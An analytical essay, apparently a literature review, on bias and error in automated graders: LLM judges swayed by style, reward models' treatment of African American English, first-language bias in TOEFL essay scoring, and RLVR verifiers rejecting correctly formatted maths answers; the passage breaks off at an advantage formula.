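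Clear presentation often deserves credit. A reader can check a clear argument more quickly, and the losing side in a legal dispute should be able to understand why it lost. The Polish exam allots 10 marks to language, but a well-written draft with fewer than 40 marks for substance must still fail.

If an essay is marked out of 90 for substance and 10 for language, presentation becomes a problem when it also affects the marks for substance. Suppose a sound draft in clumsy prose deserves 60 for substance and 3 for language, a total of 63, and an unsound draft in fine prose deserves 30 and 9, a total of 39. If the marker's impression of the prose takes 15 marks off the first draft's substance and adds 15 to the second's, the totals become 48 and 54. With a pass mark of 50, the sound draft fails and the unsound one passes, even though the marker scored the language correctly.

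Separate rubric items don't prevent this. GPT-4o had a model answer and separate items for law, facts and language, but still gave 28 out of 30 for the use of legal provisions to drafts that the committee gave 0. In *Judging the Judges*, a rubric that scored clarity separately from accuracy and depth of reasoning lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 58.5%. In that test, Llama gave all its scores and its verdict in one response.

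Other evidence favours judging qualities separately. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji had evaluators rate machine-written text independently on several dimensions, each with its own ranking. This significantly improved the LLM judges' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but not those of crowd workers. Detailed rubrics help with reasoning tasks but can harm the judging of code when they include irrelevant criteria, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).

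Pairs of answers with the same content, presented differently, directly test whether markers are scoring soundness separately from clarity. The two versions may get different clarity scores but should get the same soundness score. A marker who lowers the soundness score should be able to name the premise or step that is missing or wrong. Sometimes the wording leaves it unclear whether a step is there, and a marker who can't ask the writer may have to withhold the mark.

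A developer could also have one model restate each argument as a list of premises and steps, and have a second model judge its soundness from the list alone. Another judge would score clarity from the original text. The first model might repair a bad argument or damage a good one, as Labov did when he added two premises to Larry's argument and cut part of Charles's explanation. Someone would therefore have to check a sample of the restatements against the originals, including arguments in dialects and styles that the first model handles badly.

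## Reward models and African American English

A reward model that marked down sound answers in African American English would train other models to avoid the dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found signs of such a bias in all 17 reward models they tested, though mainly in machine-translated text. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) found that the direction of the bias varied by task and by reward model.

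The two papers disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a student asks a language model in African American English whether six goes into a hundred. The model has to understand the question and choose a dialect for its reply, and a reward model may then score the reply. Misreading the question is a comprehension problem, and always replying in standard English may annoy the student, but neither is misgrading. Misgrading occurs only if the reward model gives a sound reply a lower score because of its dialect.

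### Two sets of paired texts

Mire and colleagues started with RewardBench, a benchmark in which each item has a question, a better answer and a worse one. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher. The benchmark covers areas such as helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning. The researchers removed items with code, which translation could break, leaving 1,843 items.

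The researchers translated every question and answer into African American English with two sets of rules. One set changes the grammar, for example by leaving out "is", and the other changes the spelling to suggest pronunciation, as in "wiff" for "with".

They also used 2,365 pairs that people had written. Most began as tweets in African American English, which people then rewrote in standard English. The pairs have no questions and no better or worse answers, so the researchers used them only to compare scores for the two dialects. They had to leave the question blank, which is unusual input for a reward model.

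On the translated benchmark, all 17 reward models were less accurate in African American English than in standard English, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 of them. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%.

This fall occurred either because the reward models were worse at telling good answers from bad ones in translation, or because the translation damaged the good answers more than the bad ones. A constant penalty for dialect can't explain it, because both answers in a translated item are in dialect, and taking the same amount off each would leave the choice between them unchanged.

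The second explanation fits some of the published examples. One item asked for 45 divided by 9. The rules turned the correct answer into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", but left the wrong answer, "22.5", unchanged because it contained no words. The reward model scored the wrong answer higher. In another item, the rules rewrote a refusal to reveal a partner's iPhone PIN but left the worse answer, "1234", unchanged. Mire and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures, so we can't tell how much of the overall fall has this cause.

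### Scores for the two dialects

The researchers then compared each text's score with that of its counterpart in the other dialect. The table shows how many reward models had a statistically significant preference. The effect size, d, is the average difference in score divided by a measure of spread. It is positive when standard English scores higher.

| Texts | Favoured standard English | Favoured African American English | No clear preference | Range of d |
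|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Human-written | 6 | 9 | 2 | −0.65 to 0.34 |

If the spread refers to score differences within pairs, and those differences follow a bell curve, the least biased reward model scored the standard version of a machine-translated text higher in about 67% of pairs, and the most biased did so in about 85%. With human-written text, more reward models favoured African American English than standard English.

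Mire and colleagues also used an automatic dialect classifier to check whether scores fell as texts became more typical of African American English. On the human-written texts, scores fell for 9 of the 17 reward models. This partly supports the machine-translated result, but it is weaker evidence than the matched pairs because it compares texts on different subjects. One reward model scored the standard version higher within pairs but gave higher scores to texts more typical of the dialect.

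In a further test, with questions in African American English, every reward model scored a reply in standard English higher than the same reply translated into the dialect, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. Mire and colleagues conclude that reward models steer conversations towards standard English. But the question's dialect made little difference. The effect sizes averaged 0.57 after these questions and 0.62 after questions in standard English. The test may therefore have measured again the low scores that the models give to translated answers. These scores would push a model away from the dialect only if natural dialect replies scored as badly as the translated ones.

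### How good the translations are

Three speakers of African American English had checked the grammar rules on a large sample of sentences and found each rule's changes acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. But a long answer needs many changes. If each change independently has a 91.4% chance of being acceptable, ten changes will all be acceptable only about 41% of the time.

The spelling rules are more doubtful. Speakers who rated translated social media posts gave them 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but 3.01 for naturalness. In the RewardBench translations, "healthy ways to manage any negative feelings" became "healthy wase to manned any negative feelings". Another translation replaced "I cannot fulfill that request" with "I cannot fulfill no request", which turns a refusal of one request into a refusal of all requests. A fair grader might well give these versions lower scores because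 they are harder to read or have a different meaning.

The translations don't closely resemble natural African American English either. Translating the better answers with the rules raised the classifier's average score for the dialect only from 0.06 to 0.10, whereas the human-written dialect texts scored 0.39. The classifier is based on tweets, so it may score long answers inaccurately.

The human-written pairs have the opposite problem, because the dialect text is usually the original and the standard version is the rewrite. If reward models simply preferred originals to rewrites, they would favour standard English in the machine-translated pairs and African American English in the human-written ones. The table shows roughly this pattern, though six reward models do not fit it.

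*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses a design that could help to separate the effects of dialect from those of translation errors. The researchers had a language model translate 17,479 tweets from African American English into standard English and back again. Six language models then labelled each version positive, negative or neutral. Among tweets whose back-translation sounded natural to speakers of the dialect and got the same label as the original, the standard version got a different label between 13% and 48% of the time, depending on the model. Translation errors explained only a small part of the disagreement. Judging sentiment is very different from judging soundness, but using the same three versions of an answer would test a reward model better than using two.

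### The same answer after two versions of a question

For the main reward test, Elle replaced rule-based translation with ReDial, the set of reasoning problems that speakers of African American English rewrote for Lin and colleagues. Ten reward models each scored the correct answer to a problem twice, once after the standard version and once after the dialect version. The answer was identical both times, so the test covers how reward models handle dialect questions but not how they score dialect answers.

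Eight of the ten reward models scored answers significantly differently after standard English than after African American English. Five gave higher scores after the standard version and three after the dialect version. Two reward models from the Allen Institute for AI were the same size and came from the same family of language models, but one started from a base model and the other from a version already trained to follow instructions. The first scored answers 0.41 points higher after standard English, and the second scored them 0.19 points higher after African American English.

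The direction of the difference also changed with the task. Averaged over all ten reward models, scores for algorithm problems were 0.43 points higher after standard English, while scores after the dialect were 0.08 points higher for logic and 0.14 points higher for planning. There was no clear difference for mathematics. All the effects were small, with d no larger than 0.25 in either direction. Elle writes that every reward model changes direction by topic, but the published task figures pool all ten, so they don't show whether each one does. Reward models with wide scoring scales also count for more in these averages.

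It is unclear whether these gaps are harmful. Training on comparisons does not determine how a reward model's scores for one question relate to its scores for another. The model could therefore add 0.4 points to every answer to the standard version of a problem and still rank the answers to each version correctly. Training methods that compare several attempts at the same problem, as QED-Nano's did, would cancel out the extra 0.4.

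To find misgrading, a researcher would need to score wrong answers as well as correct ones, and vary their dialect. Speakers of African American English could rewrite a correct and an incorrect standard English solution to each ReDial problem, giving four solutions per problem. If the reward model scored the correct dialect solution above the incorrect dialect one but below the incorrect standard one, it would be able to follow the reasoning but give dialect more weight than correctness. If it could not tell the two dialect solutions apart, poor comprehension of the dialect would be a more likely explanation.

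### Words on their own

Elle tested whether reward models give dialect vocabulary lower scores by having each model score single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Some tokens, such as "wanna" and "lil", came only from dialect texts, and others, such as "Calculate" and "regardless", only from standard ones. The dialect tokens scored higher by an average of 0.55 points across five dialects, and by 0.50 points for African American English alone.

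This is compatible with a penalty for whole problems in dialect, because a word's effect on a reward model's score depends on the surrounding words and the question. A reward model might give "lil" a decent score as an answer to a casual question, yet have trouble interpreting a word problem that contains it. The correct number would then seem a worse match for the problem and score lower.

The tokens also differ in meaning. "Calculate" is an odd choice for the greatest thing ever in any dialect, so a reward model could score it low for that reason. The test is good evidence against a blanket penalty for dialect words, but it doesn't establish that reward models score the dialect favourably.

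### Correcting a bias that changes direction

A constant penalty would be fairly easy to correct. If a reward model took 0.3 points off every answer in African American English, a developer could measure the penalty on content-matched pairs and add 0.3 points back, provided software could reliably recognise the dialect.

If a reward model's scores for dialect answers varied by task as Elle found for dialect questions, the average penalty would be about 0.06 points. The table shows the effect of the developer adding 0.06 to every dialect score. A positive figure means the model favours standard English.

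| Task | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 | +0.37 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Logic | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| Planning | −0.14 | −0.20 |

The gaps would now average about zero, but their typical size, ignoring direction, would rise slightly, from 0.17 to 0.18. A separate correction for each task would work better, but the developer would have to measure it again for each new reward model and would have no figure for untested tasks.

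An audit that reported only the average could also miss the problem. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models preferred text that went against stereotypes of race and religion, but text that matched stereotypes of gender and profession. These opposite biases nearly cancelled out in the total. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with reward models that favour the writing style of particular language models. The researchers reduced some other biases, but this one was mixed up with content and varied with the prompt, and they conclude that a simple correction applied everywhere cannot work.

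### Where the difference comes from

Reward models usually start as language models, so they may inherit their difficulty with dialect. Lin and colleagues found that nearly all the language models they tested in 2024 solved significantly fewer ReDial problems in African American English. The average success rate without step-by-step prompting fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. Some errors were misreadings. When a problem included "you gon' write a python function, python_function", GPT-4o took it as a general statement and missed the instruction to name the function python_function.

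Elle repeated the test on newer models with a cleaned-up version of the problems. GPT-5.5, reasoning step by step, solved 91.1% of them in standard English and 88.0% in African American English. All eight models did worse on the dialect, whether or not they reasoned step by step.

One possible cause of the accuracy gap is the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens before a model processes it. It might keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into three pieces. Elle made nine models process the problems one character at a time, so that neither dialect had the benefit of familiar chunks. The gap widened for five models and narrowed for four, with no significant overall change. Uneven splitting of the questions themselves is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. But the models had learned from ordinary tokens, so uneven splitting during training could have left a lasting effect.

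Elle also compared gradients to see whether the two dialects would affect training differently. A gradient shows how much, and in which direction, a model's error on a text would change if each of its parameters changed slightly. Training on two texts with similar gradients would change the model in similar ways. The two dialect versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, where 1 means the gradients point in the same direction and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Two unrelated documents in standard English had a similarity of 0.57. Deleting 15% of the characters from a problem in standard English had about the same effect as changing its dialect, leaving a similarity of 0.36.

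Elle infers that the dialect version is harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard text. But the comparison varies both dialect and content, since the matched versions present the same problem in two dialects and the unrelated documents are different texts in standard English. Elle does not report a comparison of standard problems with unrelated dialect problems, which would show how much the shared content contributes. The gradients also come from predicting the exact wording of each problem, so they should depend heavily on wording. Elle trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments can't identify when in training the difference arises.

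Mire and colleagues suggest that a simpler partial cause is the scarcity of African American English in reward models' training data. They could examine public preference data for 13 of their 17 reward models. These data averaged between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for human-written dialect texts on the same scale.

### Attempted remedies

As a possible remedy, Lin and colleagues told language models to rephrase each problem in standard English before answering it. This generally raised success rates for both dialects, but the models still did worse on dialect problems with the extra step than on standard problems without it. They also produced more text, so a dialect speaker would pay more for less accurate answers. A grader that rephrased dialect answers might also change their reasoning, as any restatement might.

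*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested a remedy for models' tendency to continue dialect text in standard English. For example, after the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The researchers recorded each model's internal activity while it processed matched texts in the two dialects, and averaged the difference. They then added a multiple of this difference to the activity in four of the model's layers as it ran. This technique, called activation steering, needs no retraining.

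Steering raised the share of dialect texts that the models continued in dialect by 18 to 24 percentage points, to between 50% and 66%. It changed their choices after standard English by at most three points. Three native speakers compared 200 pairs of continuations without knowing which came from the steered model. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect 73% of the time and the unsteered one 10%. The speakers belonged to the research team, but the blind comparison limits the effect of any bias.

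Such a model might not please its users. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Someone may want a model to understand and fairly grade African American English without wanting it to reply in the dialect.

Changing how a model replies does not fix bias in a reward model's grading. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), an earlier paper by Elle, found that prompting reward models to reflect the preferences of particular social groups was not enough to overcome their biases, though it studied opinions on controversial topics, not dialect. Developers could also try activation steering on a reward model, but current steering methods push every text in the same direction. If the bias does change with the task, steering may have the same problem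 as adding 0.06 points to every score.

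## Essays by writers of eleven first languages

Researchers who study first-language bias usually compare a model's scores with human ones, because they have no natural pairs of essays with the same content by writers of different first languages. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, did this for 12,100 essays. Relative to the human raters, the model gave higher scores to writers with European first languages than to writers with East Asian ones. However, an unbiased scorer could have produced much of the same gap.

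### The TOEFL essays

The essays come from the TOEFL, an English test that many universities require of foreign applicants. The candidates took it in 2006 and 2007, and each answered one of eight questions, such as whether the best way to travel is in a group with a guide. There are 1,100 essays for each of 11 first languages. At least two trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 5, but the public data include only a band: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5).

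Gayed used Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, after fine-tuning it on 480 other TOEFL essays and their human scores. Those essays answered two questions that were not among the eight in the test. The model put 77.8% of the test essays in the same band as the human raters, whereas calling every essay medium would have matched the raters on 54.3%. Its agreement with the raters was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and larger disagreements count for more. It was off by two bands on only two essays, and the surviving text of both breaks off in mid-sentence.

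Gayed compared the model's scores for different first languages within each human band. Essays by writers with a European first language scored higher than those by writers with an East Asian one in every band, by 0.21 points for low essays, 0.33 for medium and 0.30 for high. The "offset" below is the average difference, in standard deviations, between a group's scores and those of other essays in the same human band.

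| First language | Share that human raters put in the high band | Model's offset |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | +0.29 |
| French | 41.8% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28.5% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23.0% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18.1% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 |

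These offsets can change an essay's band. Among essays that human raters had put in the high band, the model did the same for 85.6% of those by German speakers but only 51.6% of those by Japanese speakers. Among essays that the raters had put in the low band, it put 52% of those by speakers of European languages in a higher band, compared with 34% of those by speakers of East Asian languages.

Gayed ruled out the simple explanation that the model scored a group higher if it had seen more of that group's essays in training. The training set had similar numbers of essays by Korean speakers (56) and Spanish speakers (52), but the two groups' offsets have opposite signs.

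### How much of the gap could be real

Gayed acknowledges that the bands are too coarse to show whether the model is biased. The high band includes essays scored 4 or 5. If the German speakers' high-band essays were mostly near 5 and the Japanese speakers' mostly near 4, a fair model would score the German ones higher.

The table suggests that something like this happened, because the model's offset closely follows the share of essays that human raters put in the high band, with a correlation of 0.94 across the 11 languages. A group with more high-band essays will usually also have stronger essays within each band. This also explains why the split between European and East Asian languages fits the results only loosely. Hindi speakers have a larger offset than Spanish or Italian speakers, and they also wrote more high-band essays.

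We can roughly estimate the size of this effect by assuming that the human scores in each language group follow a bell curve. The share of essays in each band implies an average score of about 3.6 for the European-language group and 3.1 for the East Asian one. The second column of figures below shows the gap we should then expect within each band.

Random error in the human marking adds to these gaps. Suppose two essays, one from each group, both get a 3. The one from the group that averages 3.6 is more likely to have been marked too low, so a scorer that measured quality perfectly would, on average, score it slightly higher than the other. The last column assumes that marking error accounts for a fifth of the variance in human scores within each group, which is a guess.

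| Band | Gap in the model's scores | Expected gap from coarse bands | Expected gap with marking error too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

On these assumptions, real differences in quality would account for about half the gap in the lower two bands and nearly three quarters of it in the high band. The rest might be bias, or the assumptions might be wrong. Gayed suggests using the original scores or re-rating a sample of the essays. The original scores would be more precise than the bands but would still contain marking error, so several new ratings of each essay would be better.

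Even then, the human raters might be biased, and comparing a model with them can only reveal a bias they do not share. If the raters marked Korean speakers down by half a point and the model learned to do the same, the model's offset would be zero. If the raters were lenient towards Korean speakers, the model's lower scores might be more accurate. Earlier studies differ on whether human raters are harsh or forgiving towards second-language errors.

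Gayed finds support in a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on essays from the same collection. Their model gave higher scores than the human raters did to all four groups they tested, and the gap was largest for German speakers. This makes it less likely that the offset is specific to Gemma. But the human raters also scored German speakers highest of the four groups, so the same statistical effects may have contributed to both results.

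Like the Georgia examination, the TOEFL tests English and gives each essay a single overall score. So even if an offset were entirely due to bias, it would not show that the model had misjudged anyone's reasoning.

### Recognising a non-native writer

A scorer might lower an essay's mark because the writing suggests who the author is. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested whether GPT-4o does this, using 5,592 argumentative essays by American school students on six topics. In one session, they asked GPT-4o whether each essay's writer was a native English speaker. In a separate session, they gave it a marking rubric and three sample essays and asked it to score each essay from 1 to 6. They repeated each task five times with reworded prompts.

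Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's scoring is more biased when it correctly identifies a student's first-language background. In those cases, its scores differed from human scores by 0.21 points more for non-native writers than for native ones. When it guessed wrongly or was uncertain, its scores differed from human scores by 0.04 points less for non-native writers than for native ones.

This does not show that recognising the writers caused the errors. GPT-4o made its guess and scored the essay in separate sessions, so it did not have the guess available when scoring. It may simply score essays with many second-language features less accurately. If so, the gap in scoring errors between non-native and native writers would be wide among correctly identified students, because the non-native writers in that group would mostly be those whose essays have many such features, and the native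 writers those whose essays have few. The gap would shrink or reverse among misidentified students, who include native writers whose essays look non-native. Yang and colleagues found this pattern.

GPT-4o was not especially good at guessing who was a native speaker, either. It was right about 82% of the time when it gave a definite answer, but 90% of the students were native speakers, so calling everyone native would have done better. It beat that rule only on distance learning, the topic that supplied 374 of the 561 non-native essays and so has a large influence on the overall result. On another topic, whether extracurricular activities should be mandatory, the pattern reversed, and the errors were 0.19 points smaller for the non-native writers GPT-4o had identified.

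It is also unclear whether the errors lower non-native students' marks. In a regression by Yang and colleagues, correct identification is associated with a larger "error" for non-native writers. Some average errors in the regression are negative, which suggests that the errors are signed, but the paper does not explain whether a positive error means that GPT-4o's score was too high or too low. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Yancey and colleagues in which GPT-4's scoring bias did not vary significantly with first language.

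A more direct test would give GPT-4o the same essay twice, labelled once as a native speaker's and once as a non-native speaker's. Any consistent difference in its responses would come from the label.

### Kaplan's lines and circles

Gayed suggests that the model may be reacting to how writers organise an essay as well as to their grammar. In the 1966 article that founded contrastive rhetoric, the linguist Robert Kaplan argued that cultures organise arguments differently. *New Directions in Contrastive Rhetoric* (Connor, 2002) summarises his five patterns. English essays go straight to the point, while essays in Semitic languages build up parallel clauses. Essays in what Kaplan called "Oriental" languages approach the subject indirectly and reach the point at the end. Essays in Romance languages and in Russian, which he treated as two separate patterns, include material that an English reader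 would think irrelevant.

As an example, here are two answers to the question about tour guides. The first states its thesis at the start:

> It is better to travel alone than with a guide. A group with a timetable can't stop whenever someone finds something interesting. My mother once had to leave a temple just as a carpenter offered to show her his work.

The second starts with the story and delays the thesis:

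> My mother once visited a temple where a carpenter was at work. He offered to show her what he was doing, but the guide had a timetable and the group had to leave. A tour group can't stop whenever someone finds something interesting. It is better to travel alone.

Both essays give the same reasons for the same conclusion, and the reasoning is equally strong in each. If a marker gives the second essay a lower mark for reasoning, that is style bias. But if the second writer had left out the sentence about groups, the reader would have to work out the general reason from a single story, and a marker could fairly say that the essay had not stated it.

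Some later research supports the idea that such preferences exist. Mok's *Contrastive Rhetoric and the Japanese Writer of EFL* (1993) describes a study by Kobayashi in which Japanese writers tended to move from the specific to the general and draw on their own experience, while Americans tended to start with the general point. The linguist John Hinds grouped Japanese with Chinese, Korean and Thai as languages whose writers use "delayed introduction of purpose". He also argued that Japanese readers expect to work out connections for themselves, while English readers expect the writer to spell them out.

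Critics have objected to both Kaplan's evidence and his categories. According to Mok, Kaplan based his claims on more than 600 English compositions, many by writers who were still learning the language. Students struggling with vocabulary may organise an essay badly in any culture. Ryuko Kubota, a professor of language education, noticed this problem when she taught Japanese to American graduate students. In Balyasnikova's *Interview with Dr. Ryuko Kubota* (2015), she recalls believing Kaplan's claim that English writing is straight and "Oriental" writing is circular. That claim implied that her American students would write clear, linear essays in Japanese, but many of their essays lacked coherence and effective organisation.

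Schooling may also explain some of what Kaplan attributed to culture. Mok says that students in Japan got little instruction in writing, even in Japanese, and seldom practised under a teacher's guidance after junior high school. Their essays might be loosely organised because nobody had taught the students to plan an essay, rather than because the students had a different "sequence of thought", as Kaplan put it.

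The categories don't fit professional writing very well. Connor describes Scollon and Scollon's comparison of how 14 newspapers in Hong Kong and mainland China reported the same story, some in English and some in Chinese. In both languages, some reports put the main point first and others built up to it. Finnish researchers placed their main point later than native English speakers did, although Kaplan associated the delayed point with Asia. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) cites a study that found applied linguistics abstracts from Chinese-language journals had fewer hedges, such as "perhaps", and more emphatic words than those from English-language journals. This finding conflicts with the idea that Chinese writers are always indirect.

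Kubota and others also accuse contrastive rhetoric of stereotyping writers and of implying that Western writing is superior. Connor replies that the critics overlook how much the field has changed. Kaplan himself later accepted that writers can use every pattern in any language, and claimed only that each language has its preferences. This weaker claim fits the evidence better, but it would be a poor guide to marking, because a marker who knows what Japanese writers commonly prefer still knows little about how one Japanese student has organised one essay.

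The weaker claim does not settle whether an unfamiliar pattern is sound, either. The translation scholar Basil Hatim, whom Connor quotes, thinks Arabic writers often state a thesis and support it, while Western writers more often set out an opposing view and rebut it. He insists the Arabic texts are no less logical. He is right that an argument can be sound without a rebuttal. But an essay that ignores a serious objection may support its conclusion less well, wherever the writer learned to argue. A marker therefore needs to ask whether there was a serious objection to answer.

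### Changing the order of an argument

A marker, human or model, may penalise a delayed thesis simply because the rubric requires an early one. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) includes an Estonian-language prompt for marking exam essays. An introduction gets full marks only if it gives the background to the problem and presents one clearly worded main claim or question. An essay could therefore open by asking whether guides improve a holiday and save its answer for the end, but one that opened with the carpenter and no question would probably lose marks, even if the model followed the rubric perfectly.

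Evidence on how models react to order when the rubric does not mention it is harder to find. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) asked language models to rank the arguments in a debate by strength. The correct ranking came from a formal method in which an argument becomes stronger when another supports it and weaker when another attacks it. The researchers then rearranged each debate in five random ways without changing which arguments supported or attacked which. The models' rankings generally became less accurate, so the models seem to have relied partly on the order of the debate.

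The result suggests that a model may misjudge an argument presented in an unexpected order. But the study shuffled the arguments at random, whereas a writer who delays a thesis usually prepares the reader for it. Human readers would probably also find a shuffled debate harder to follow. The test measured how accurately the models ranked arguments, not whether they gave lower marks for an unusual order.

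A search of recent preprints found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which a model scored both an original essay and a version with the same reasoning, rewritten to delay the thesis or argue through a story. Education journals may contain such an experiment. If they don't, the central question in the debate about cultural style remains untested for language models.

Such a test would be fairly cheap to run. Experienced writers could take 100 essays, half with sound arguments and half with a known flaw, and write two versions of each, one with the thesis first and one with it last. Other readers would check that both versions gave the same reasons, and a model would then give each version separate scores for reasoning and organisation.

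### Nonsense that scored well

Automatic scorers can also reward an essay that only appears to make an argument. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built the BABEL generator, which turned a few keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay full of long words. Commercial scoring engines of the time gave some of these essays high marks. The engines relied heavily on measurable features such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure, so they could score an essay without following its argument.

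*Beyond Agreement* (Wang, Hu and Zhao, 2024) describes a 2002 experiment that had already shown similar weaknesses. People tried to write essays that would trick a scoring system, and they succeeded by repeating, rewording or reordering material.

Wang and colleagues did something comparable to testing language models on BABEL essays, using altered essays from the same TOEFL collection that Gayed used. They shuffled all the sentences of an essay at random, which destroyed the structure of its argument but left each sentence readable. Separately, they had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite essays with grander vocabulary and more complex sentences, changing a student's "store" to an "emporium", for example.

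Shuffling the sentences lowered the average scores given by four language models by only 0.19 to 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The grander wording raised them by 0.27 to 1.19 points, and its effect was larger than that of shuffling for three of the four models, including GPT-4. Shuffling lowered the scores from older BERT-type models, which are trained on essays scored by humans, by no more than 0.06 points.

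GPT-4's written feedback showed a similar pattern. Three annotators read its comments on pairs of school essays, one original and one altered, and tried to tell from the comments alone what had changed. They detected the grander wording every time, but the shuffling in only 20% of cases. The test used only about 25 pairs for each kind of change, and GPT-4 often criticised the organisation of the originals too, which made the shuffled versions harder to pick out.

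These language models therefore made part of the same mistake as the older engines, though they lowered their scores for disorder more than the BERT models did. A shuffled essay is less extreme than a BABEL essay because it still contains real reasons, and a reader could put some of them back in order. The language models also tended to mark strictly, so some original scores may have been too low to fall much further. GPT-4o provided a closer parallel to BABEL when it gave 85 marks out of 100 to a Polish legal draft that the examiners found incomprehensible. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, and developers could easily check by including shuffled and meaningless essays in their tests.

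## Correct answers rejected by automatic checkers during training

In RLVR, a verifier can reject a right answer to a mathematics problem because of the form it is written in. One half can appear as 1/2, 0.5, 50% or "one half", and the verifier may fail to match these. This can happen even though checking a single final answer and ignoring the prose seems to avoid most of the trouble with essays.

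### From answer to verdict

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give a typical example of a checker rejecting a correct answer. The problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, if each has a 1/5 chance of having it. A language model used the right formula and answered 0.028672, which exactly equals the 448/15625 in the answer key.

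A rule-based verifier handles such an answer in three steps:

1. It extracts the final answer. The prompt tells the model to put its answer in a typeset box, so the program finds the last box and takes its contents, here 0.028672.
2. It normalises the answer and the key by removing differences that shouldn't matter, such as extra spaces or dollar signs.
3. It compares the two.

The simplest comparison checks whether the characters match, so it rejects 0.028672 when the reference answer is 448/15,625. A numerical comparison would divide 448 by 15,625 and accept the answer. A symbolic comparison uses algebra software, which can recognise that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1.

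In this case the rule-based checker rejected the answer, and so did an LLM verifier, a language model that gives the verdict in place of fixed rules. Math-Verify, a widely used checking program, accepted it. On 500 problems from a standard mathematics benchmark, Cai and colleagues counted these errors:

| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 52 | 0 |
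| LLM verifier | 81 | 168 |

The paper gives these counts as percentages of all 500 answers, such as 10.4% for the 52 rejections, which makes the error rates look lower than they are. If half the answers were right, the rule-based checker would have rejected 21% of the right answers, and the LLM verifier would have accepted 68% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones. The verifier's verdicts would then be almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

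### How often right answers fail

Counting false negatives usually takes a person, or a better checker, to decide which rejected answers were right. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this by starting from the answer key. Xin rewrites a key in a way that cannot change its mathematical meaning, for example by adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced, and submits the result as an answer. Such an answer is still right, so any rejection is a false negative. Xin used 4,990 keys and 43 kinds of rewrite, including some designed to make the answer wrong, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers.

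| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math's string normaliser | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Program returned no verdict (all failures) |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

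The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs they both judged. A model's benchmark score can therefore depend heavily on a setting that, according to Xin, papers almost never report.

The audit involved no training, and its 53.8% does not mean that training with that setting would lose nearly half of all right answers. Language models may seldom put a full stop inside the answer box, while the audit tested such changes thousands of times. Xin also scored each verifier only on the kinds of answer it is supposed to handle, so the test differed slightly among the four. The main finding is still useful, because a programmer can remove stray full stops and line breaks much more easily than add new algebra to a program.

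Looser comparison can let wrong answers through. The verifier with three kinds of comparison accepts any number within 0.01% of the key. This would help with a rounded decimal, but the verifier also accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000. When Xin submitted answers that were wrong by one, this verifier rejected all those it could judge with keys below 10,000 and accepted all those with larger keys.

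*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, is the best overview of how checkers handle answers that models actually wrote. In one of these studies, rule-based checkers accepted hardly any wrong answers but rejected 7% to 14% of correct ones in mathematics. They rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers in general science, perhaps because science answers more often contain words and units.

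Another study in the review examined 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were right. Some papers confuse this figure with the false negative rate, which is the share of right answers that were rejected. If a checker rejected 1,000 answers, of which 385 were right, and accepted another 2,000 right ones, its false negative rate would be 16%.

### What happens after a rejection

RLVR often uses a group-relative update like the one that trained QED-Nano, which makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The common version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards:

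advantage = (reward − group mean) / standard deviation.

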